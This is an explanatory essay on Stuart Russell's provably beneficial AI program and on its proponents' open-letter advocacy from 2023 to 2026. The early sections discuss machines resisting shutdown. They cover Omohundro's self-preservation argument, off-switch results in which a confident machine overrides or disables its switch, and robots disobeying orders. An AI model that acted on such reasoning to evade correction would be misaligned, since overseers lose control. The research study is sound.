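# How the proponents of provably beneficial AI turned to public advocacy after 2022

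## The research program and its proponents before 2023

Provably beneficial AI is a research program in computer science that aims to design AI systems that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to make people better off. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, leads it, and most of the researchers who developed it with him worked at or came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), its base at Berkeley since 2016. In its early years the program consisted mostly of mathematical models of a machine and a person, and theorems about when the machine leaves the person in charge. From 2023 its proponents became far more visible in politics. They signed open letters, testified to lawmakers and, together with researchers in AI ethics, founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. One has to know where they started to judge how much their message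 and priorities changed and whether that coalition explains the change.

### The standard model and its fault

Russell criticizes the method AI researchers have mostly used since the middle of the twentieth century, in which the designer supplies an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the standard model. A route planner, for example, is given a cost function and looks for the path that minimizes it. A reinforcement learning system is given a numerical reward and learns by trial and error whatever behavior collects the most of it. Economists, statisticians and control engineers work in much the same way.

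Giving a machine a fixed objective works for chess, where the rules define winning. Outside such settings, people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which the best policy for a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. Russell's favorite real example is social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that algorithms designed to maximize clicks learn to make users more predictable, and that this may contribute to polarization.

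Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that a nearly complete objective can still lead to a bad result. They modeled a world with limited resources in which a person values several things and the machine's objective includes only some of them. Under precisely stated conditions, a machine that keeps optimizing such an objective reduces the person's overall welfare without limit. The person does better if they can revise the objective along the way.

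A capable machine may interfere with attempts to revise its objective. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to keep itself running, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective if it is switched off. Russell makes the same point with the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's "dead".

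### Assistance games

Russell explained the alternative to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). It rests on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from what people do.

Uncertainty about the true objective changes a machine's behavior when the machine can still learn about that objective from what humans do. If it can never learn more, it may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average, which puts it back in the standard model.

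An assistance game is the mathematical form of this idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a person and a machine, and one reward function with a parameter, θ, that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The machine also revises its estimate of θ from what the person did.

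Because the person and the robot share the payoff, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, after which a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person slightly prefers paperclips, valuing them at 0.51 each and staples at 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that knew nothing of this preference beforehand would infer a strong one and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot infers that the person values the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Watching a person do what would be best when working alone is therefore not, in general, the best way for a machine to learn what the person wants.

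The paper's main theorem reduces the search for the best pair of strategies to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the machine need only track the state of the world and its current beliefs about θ. This problem is still hard to solve, and the reduction assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational.

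### The off switch

The result that proponents cite most often comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues considered a machine that could disable its own off switch. The machine can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the machine cannot tell which.

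| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a perfect judge beats acting by 4 points. The machine gains from the off switch because the person presses it only when the action would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly and the machine gives some probability both to the action helping and to it doing harm, deferring is strictly better than acting or switching itself off.

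The advantage shrinks when the person is fallible. Deferring then yields 6 − 10e, which exceeds 2 only when e is below 0.4, the probability that the machine would do harm by acting on its own best guess. More generally, if the machine thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, it defers only when e is below 1 − p. In this example, then, the machine defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself.

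A machine that is 95 percent confident will leave its off switch alone only if the person errs less than 5 percent of the time, and a machine that is certain will do so only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and think it is sometimes correct. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) arrives at the same condition, that with a fallible person only an uncertain machine leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of error is slightly more forgiving than a constant error rate e, because in it people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Here both outcomes have the same stakes, so the two give the same result.

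Making the machine very unsure of itself does not work either, because it would then defer all the time and be of little use. In their simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported.

### What "provably" covers

The theorems are about averages within a model. "Beneficial" means that the person's expected reward is higher with the machine than without it. In the example, a person who errs one time in ten gets 5 points on average with a machine that defers, compared with zero without the machine, but the harmful action still goes ahead in 4 percent of cases.

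The proof also depends on several assumptions. The machine's payoff must actually be the person's welfare, which depends on how its designers built it. The person must understand what the machine proposes and judge it well enough. The off-switch game has a single decision, and the person's response is the machine's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last point an important limitation, because a machine with another source might disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide for itself.

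The most fragile assumption seems to be that the machine's beliefs are sound. If the true probability in the earlier example was 0.6, the machine that was 95 percent confident would still override a person who errs one time in ten, because that is the right choice given its beliefs. It would earn 2 on average, whereas deferring would have earned 5.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this problem over many rounds of orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They proved that the ideal machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With an imperfect person, their simulated machine obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. This is an improvement if the machine's model of the person is right. When the model omitted something the person cared about, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always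 obeyed. Irrelevant features in the model made the machine more obedient. Milli and colleagues thought it almost certain that real models of human preferences would be wrong somewhere, and advised designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

Russell has been fairly open about these limits. In an early essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he claimed provable benefit "at least in simple cases" and under assumptions that he called reasonable "if not strictly true". His 2022 essay lists further unsolved problems. People sometimes act against their own preferences, as when a chess player who wants to win makes a losing move. Their preferences also conflict with other people's and change over time, and a machine might learn to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Summaries by others can be less careful. In announcing an award to Russell, AAAI (2025), the main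 scientific society for AI, wrote that "assistance game solvers are provably beneficial to humans" and mentioned no assumptions.

Russell wrote in 2022 that developers were building almost all AI systems within the standard model. The theorems therefore gave no assurance about the products companies were selling.

### The proponents and two neighboring fields

Russell was well known before this research as co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard textbook on AI. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) credits five collaborators. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was first author of both 2016 papers, and Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, Berkeley computer scientists, co-wrote them with him and Russell. Smitha Milli led the work on obedience, and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist, brought in the study of how people think.

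The proponents gained an institution in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with global catastrophic risks, awarded Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) lists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of Michigan among the co-investigators. It also names the Future of Life Institute (FLI) among the additional funders. FLI campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, and in 2023 it published the letter calling for a pause in training the strongest AI systems.

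The program is part of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. One of the field's central concerns is misalignment, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines as an AI choosing its behavior by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Researchers also work on harmful side effects, systems that exploit loopholes in their reward, and systems that behave differently in use than in training.

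AI ethics studies fairness, accountability and the social harms of AI systems in use. Its researchers ask questions such as whether a system treats some groups worse than others, who answers for its mistakes, and what surveillance or disinformation it makes possible. In the 2022 essay, Russell acknowledged these concerns and praised other authors for addressing them. He then turned to the problem he worked on, the loss of control over machines more capable than people, which he treated as compatible with those concerns.

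### Advocacy before 2023

Russell was campaigning before CHAI existed, first against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Kay Firth-Butterfield, introducing him on the Radio Davos episode *The promises and perils of AI*, recalled meeting him in 2014 at a lecture in Britain on these weapons.

In January 2015 he was among the first to sign an open letter on beneficial AI, which FLI hosted. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and proposed no restrictions, which made it easy to sign. Other signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind; Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory; and Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired an AAAI committee on AI's impact and ethical issues. Some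 people still called the accompanying research agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) rejected in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015), went much further. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, on the grounds that they would be cheap, need no rare materials and soon reach terrorists and dictators. According to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), the letter was Russell's idea, and he wanted an international treaty. Tegmark reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the day after its announcement. Part of the motive was to protect the field, because Russell feared that killer robots would turn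 the public against AI research in general.

He also presented the technical program to general audiences. He gave a TED talk on its principles in 2017 and a keynote at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in 2020. In 2021 he delivered the BBC's Reith Lectures, four talks given across Britain. He was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen for the series (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell*, 2021).

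Advocacy and calls for prohibition both predate 2023, though they later changed in degree and subject. Before then, Russell sought a ban on one use of AI, but for general-purpose systems he mainly asked for better research. In the early essay on provable benefit, he answered critics who said that nobody can control research by writing that "no one is arguing that AI research be curtailed". He added that scientists could restrain it if necessary, as biologists had done with human genetic engineering. As late as spring 2022, he thought researchers should first agree on designs for provably beneficial AI, so that policymakers would have something concrete to base regulation on. He was less hopeful about enforcement, given how badly the world has done at containing malware.

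## What the open letters of 2023 to 2026 asked for and who signed

In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking companies to pause development of their strongest general-purpose AI systems, a demand unlike his earlier ones. Over the next three years he and other proponents signed further statements with different organizers and demands. Signed statements are the easiest evidence of the change to find because they have dates, exact wording and lists of names, but it is also easy to read too much into them.

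### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audits, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

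The main reason FLI gave was that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace it, or risk losing control of civilization. Many people outside AI safety were already worried about the first two harms. The letter also cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models, alongside AI safety books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. By 31 March, four experts had expressed concern about the letter's use of their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

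The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. These proposals got less attention than the pause.

None of the letter's requests was specific to provably beneficial AI. FLI wanted researchers to make "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer and easier to interpret, whereas Russell argues that the standard model's basic design is wrong. A company could have met the letter's terms without building an assistance game. The letter came closest to the research program in a sentence that put the burden of proof on developers, asking them to build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

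Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, gave a partial answer. A pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, because computation is a fair proxy for how powerful the resulting system is. This leaves open who would inspect the data centers.

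### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, asked for much less. Its single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy proposal, deadline or argument. In a short preamble, the Center explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

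The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) gives the reasons for the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the moment to the time when nuclear scientists were discussing the atomic bomb before they built it. He argued for setting up institutions before the danger arrived, noting that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19. He also mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the sentence that people signed did not include them.

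Because the new letter asked for less than the pause letter, it attracted people who had a great deal to lose from a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. Altman, of OpenAI, had complained that the earlier letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the new letter, and none of the three had to change what his company was building to do so.

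### Which proponents signed

Russell and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, signed both. The record for the others is less complete because only early copies of the pause letter's signatory list survive.

| Proponent | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Mark Nitzberg | Signed | Signed |
| Anca Dragan | Not on an early list | Signed |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Not on an early list | Signed |
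| Andrew Critch | Not on an early list | Signed |
| Pieter Abbeel | Not on an early list | Not among the names first displayed |

Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an early copy of the list, has about 1,340 entries, including some duplicates, or roughly 4 percent of the 31,810 signatures FLI eventually counted. Dragan, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and Critch are not on it, though any of them could have signed later. Professors cluster near the top of the list, so Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and Abbeel are unlikely to have signed early. Critch, a Berkeley researcher, also headed a company called Encultured AI, whose co-founder Nick Hay is on the list.

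False entries are a smaller worry. FLI admitted that pranksters had added some names before it was ready to publish, and then vouched for the signatories at the top of the list. Nitzberg is thirty-second on that list, and his name also appears in a copy of the letter from 29 March in e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023). The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact from the outset. Because it kept its list open, the list does not show whether Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and Critch signed on the first day or later.

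Michael Wellman, one of CHAI's original co-investigators, signed both texts, as did Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that machines would resist being switched off. Bart Selman, another co-investigator, signed the extinction statement.

The proponents seem to have agreed more readily that extinction was a serious risk than that laboratories should stop training. That would fit the difference between the two texts, but the lists of signatories can't establish it, because someone missing from the pause letter may have opposed a pause, disliked the wording, or never been invited to sign. Dragan's signature on the second text doesn't mean that her opinion changed between March and May, since that text asked for something else.

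People in AI ethics were among the pause letter's early signers, although others in the field criticized it. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is twenty-second on the list. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, also signed, as did several professors of robot ethics and technology ethics. Some cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics therefore predates IASEAI by more than a year and a half.

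### What a signature is evidence of

People who signed the letter were willing to back it in public, but they did not necessarily agree with every reason it gave. FLI acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed "a hundred percent". Most signatories had no part in drafting the letter and first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

Russell's case is stronger, because FLI staff consulted him and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio while writing the letter. Sharma (2025), writing for the World Economic Forum, quotes Russell as later rejecting the idea that it would ban AI research. He argued that the technology was moving fast and governments slowly, so a pause on developing and releasing still more powerful models was needed for regulation to "catch up".

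This reverses the order he had favored a year earlier, when he wanted researchers to agree on designs for provably beneficial AI first and lawmakers to build on them. By 2023 he was no longer willing to wait for the research. He still maintained that nobody meant to curtail AI research in general. The pause letter gives a similar assurance, describing the pause as a step back from a race to larger models.

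Russell's concern was also narrower than the letter's. When the six months ran out, he contributed a statement to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). He did not mention propaganda or jobs, but returned to the worry about control that he had been writing about for years. He recalled Alan Turing's warning in 1951 that success in AI would mean the end of human control over the future, and retold a joke he had invented out of frustration, in which an alien civilization emails humanity to announce its arrival and gets an out-of-office reply. After the pause letter, Russell wrote, humanity had returned to the office and read the email. He was crediting the letter with getting people's attention rather than with stopping any training.

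Signatures are even weaker evidence about research, since signing a letter takes a few minutes and doesn't require a laboratory to change its work. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate that December that he was "primarily an AI researcher". Finding out whether his group's work changed would require looking at its publications.

### The later texts

FLI soon broadened its subject. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, proposing three US policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats". In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter that grouped ungoverned AI with the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. These letters are good evidence of FLI's message, but they are evidence about the proponents only to the extent that the proponents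 signed or drafted them.

In March 2024, scientists made a different demand, for red lines that AI systems must never cross, whatever the benefits. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the meeting in Beijing at which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others called for them. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will stay within these limits, and gives "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as possible means. The scientists also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The demand for red lines is much closer to provably beneficial AI than the pause letter was, though a proof that a system never crosses a certain line is weaker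 than a proof that people are better off with it.

CHAI itself took up the demand in September 2025, when it organized the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a policy organization, according to the campaign's press release. Another 20 organizations were partners. Organizing a campaign takes staff time and planning, so this is stronger evidence of CHAI's priorities than any individual signature. On its website, the campaign urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

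The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. It adds that meaningful human control will become harder to exert. It does not list extinction, and a reader complained about this under the announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. The organizers replied that they had hesitated over the word and deliberately kept it out of the center of the message, because most heads of state and organizations would otherwise have refused to sign. They chose instead to focus on the loss of meaningful human control, which they said precedes most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

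This exchange is unusually direct evidence that the organizers changed a message to attract a broad coalition. But they had heads of state and organizations in mind, and the reply does not single out AI ethics researchers. The reply also suggests that the organizers' main concern stayed the same when the wording changed. Three organizations ran the campaign, so it is unclear how much CHAI's staff influenced the choice.

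The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signers want to prohibit its development until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The dangers listed in the accompanying text are economic obsolescence, disempowerment, national security risks, possible human extinction, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control.

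Russell signed the call for a prohibition described in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. FLI's newsletter lists him with Bengio, Hinton and Yao, and the other signatories range from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By 2026 FLI counted more than 134,000 signatures.

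Such breadth means that signers can understand the same sentence differently. Russell said the superintelligence statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it might cause extinction. The text says "prohibition". His reading is defensible because the prohibition lifts once its conditions are met, but it plays down public support, which is one of the two conditions. The commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* takes the statement to rule out actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, and adds that the statement need not come with a concrete policy.

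*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March 2026. FLI summarizes the choice as one between replacing humans in ever more roles, which concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, and building trustworthy AI that protects dignity and liberty and strengthens communities. The website displays 42 endorsing organizations, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. FLI and Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy also endorsed it. CHAI and IASEAI are not on the list, so the declaration shows how far FLI's coalition had spread but much less about the proponents of provably beneficial AI.

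### Did the list of harms widen?

The last column of the table gives examples of signers and endorsers from AI safety, AI ethics, labor and religious bodies, not complete counts.

| Text | Demand | Harms named | Signers and endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Propaganda, loss of jobs, replacement of humans, loss of control | Safety: Russell, Nitzberg. Ethics: Rotenberg, Ruttkamp-Bloem |
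| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Extinction | Safety: Russell, Dragan, Hadfield-Menell, Critch, Nitzberg. Ethics: Thryn Shapira, AI ethics lead at Google Photos. Religious: Peter Prove of the World Council of Churches |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | International agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, security threats, unemployment, rights violations, loss of control | Safety: CHAI and CeSIA, as organizers |
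| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support | Obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of liberties and dignity, security risks, extinction | Safety: Russell, Bengio, Hinton. Religious: several faith leaders |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | AI that serves people and leaves them in charge | Replacement of humans, concentration of power | Safety: FLI, ControlAI, Pause AI. Ethics: Center for AI and Digital Policy. Labor: AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA. Religious: Congress of Christian Leaders |

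IASEAI dates from November 2024, between the second and third entries in the table. Both 2025 texts list more concerns than the pause letter, adding human rights, civil liberties and the manipulation of children, among others. From the table alone, one might conclude that the message broadened after the proponents joined forces with AI ethics researchers.

Related texts outside the table count against that. Within nine days of the pause letter, FLI had called discrimination, bias, misinformation, concentration of economic power, harm to workers and environmental damage "deeply concerning" in its FAQ. Its joint letter on present harms appeared a year before IASEAI existed. The extinction statement was narrower, but it came from another organization that wanted a single sentence, which left little room for a list. The message therefore went from fairly broad to narrow to broader, and differences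 in organizer and format explain much of that change.

Events probably explain some of the rest. The Red Lines organizers launched their campaign by pointing to recent cases of delusion and suicide involving AI, which they called early glimpses of greater dangers. Hundreds of millions of people relied on these systems by then. Even a campaigner with no allies in AI ethics would have had more current harms to cite in 2025 than in early 2023.

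The signatories changed after 2024. Unions and religious organizations themselves endorsed the 2026 declaration, whereas the signatories of the 2023 texts were mostly individuals.

### What became of the pause

No pause followed the letter. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that September that he had not expected companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that companies acknowledged they might need to slow down but would not say when or how. Another signer, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, noted that no new laws had passed. FLI could cite congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI Act as signs of political attention.

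By then FLI was already asking for more durable measures. Its policy recommendations that autumn included registration of large accumulations of computing power, audits, and licenses for deploying powerful systems. Only developers who could prove that a system was "safe, secure, and ethical" would get a license. Unlike the proposed six-month pause, the 2025 statement has no end date, but it applies only to superintelligence. It would have let companies go on training systems well beyond GPT-4, as they had been doing.

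## AI ethics researchers' objections and the experiments that test them

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from AI ethics researchers whose work it cited. On 31 March 2023, nine days after FLI published the letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms from AI and tries to prevent them. Their earlier paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had criticized large language models for their biases and environmental costs. The disagreement over the letter was an obstacle to any coalition between AI safety and AI ethics.

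### The "Stochastic Parrots" statement

Gebru and her co-authors objected more to FLI's priorities than to its proposed remedies. They associated FLI with longtermism, the view that we should give great moral weight to the enormous number of people who may live in the far future. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quotes them calling longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems are doing now. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the dangers they listed were that companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, that synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the information people rely on, and that power collects in a few hands.

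FLI had acknowledged several of these problems in its FAQ. Both sides therefore agreed that present harms were real, but they disagreed about whether the risk of a future catastrophe was real enough to compete with those harms for attention.

The four authors also objected to the letter's language. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they argued that describing software as a powerful mind leads people to trust its output too readily and to hold the machine responsible for what its builders did. This objection also applies to the research program, because an assistance game treats the machine as a player with beliefs and choices. But Russell's complaint about the standard model is that designers specify the wrong objective, so he and the four authors could agree on who is responsible while disagreeing on how to describe the machine.

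The four researchers wanted regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and be accountable for what their products generate. The researchers also wanted regulators to stop exploitative labor practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said they agreed with a number of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They saw no value in the pause itself. In their view, companies had chosen to race toward larger models for profit, and society could choose a different course instead of just slowing down.

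Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. PC Gamer reported that FLI's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, objected instead that AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which she co-wrote, describes how the social and political effects of existing systems could magnify other existential risks. She disagreed with FLI about how AI endangers humanity, but her objection left room for cooperation, which the four authors' statement did not.

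### The distraction argument

Many critics made a version of what philosophers now call the distraction argument. It usually has three premises: talk of future catastrophe uses up something valuable, such as attention or money; the supply of it is limited; and present harms deserve it more and would otherwise have received it. The conclusion is that such talk leaves people less protected from the harms AI is causing now.

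The valuable thing differs from critic to critic, and each version needs its own evidence.

| Version | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Public attention | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms |
| Lawmakers' time | Legislators who debate catastrophe pass fewer or weaker rules on present harms |
| Money and talent | Funders and researchers who chose AI safety would otherwise have chosen AI ethics |
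| Benefit to companies | Warnings of catastrophe make companies look powerful or responsible, and help them avoid rules on present harms |

The version of the objection about companies can be true even if attention isn't scarce. A company could gain from frightening people even if the public, lawmakers and funders paid as much attention to present harms as before.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gave a different version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their version, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they promote self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk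 of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, although they allowed that some distraction is possible. Risto Uuk works at FLI, so the paper is partly a reply from the organization being criticized.

Their most general reply is that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Someone who starts thinking about how AI could cause a disaster may also notice the harm it is already doing. The volunteers who had helped write the extinction statement and gather signatures for it argued similarly in TIME, calling the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy" that makes it harder to address their common causes.

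Russell's reply addresses the premise about what deserves attention. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell argued that deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives is dangerous even if the machine is neither malevolent nor conscious, because the results are unpredictable and may be irreversible. If that is right, attention to the risk is not a distraction, even if it takes attention from other problems. This does not answer a critic who accepts the risk but thinks present victims should come first. Russell's later defense of the pause, quoted by Sharma, comes closer, because giving regulation time to catch up would also help with rules on bias or disinformation.

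Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is. Gebru and her co-authors called it "fantasized", and anyone who agrees will consider any attention to it wasted. Experiments on distraction can show whether worrying about one kind of harm makes people worry less about the other, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

### Testing public attention

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. No one took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through the platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

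Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and another about benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its impact and its likelihood within ten years. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for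 the large number of hypotheses; a small one means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
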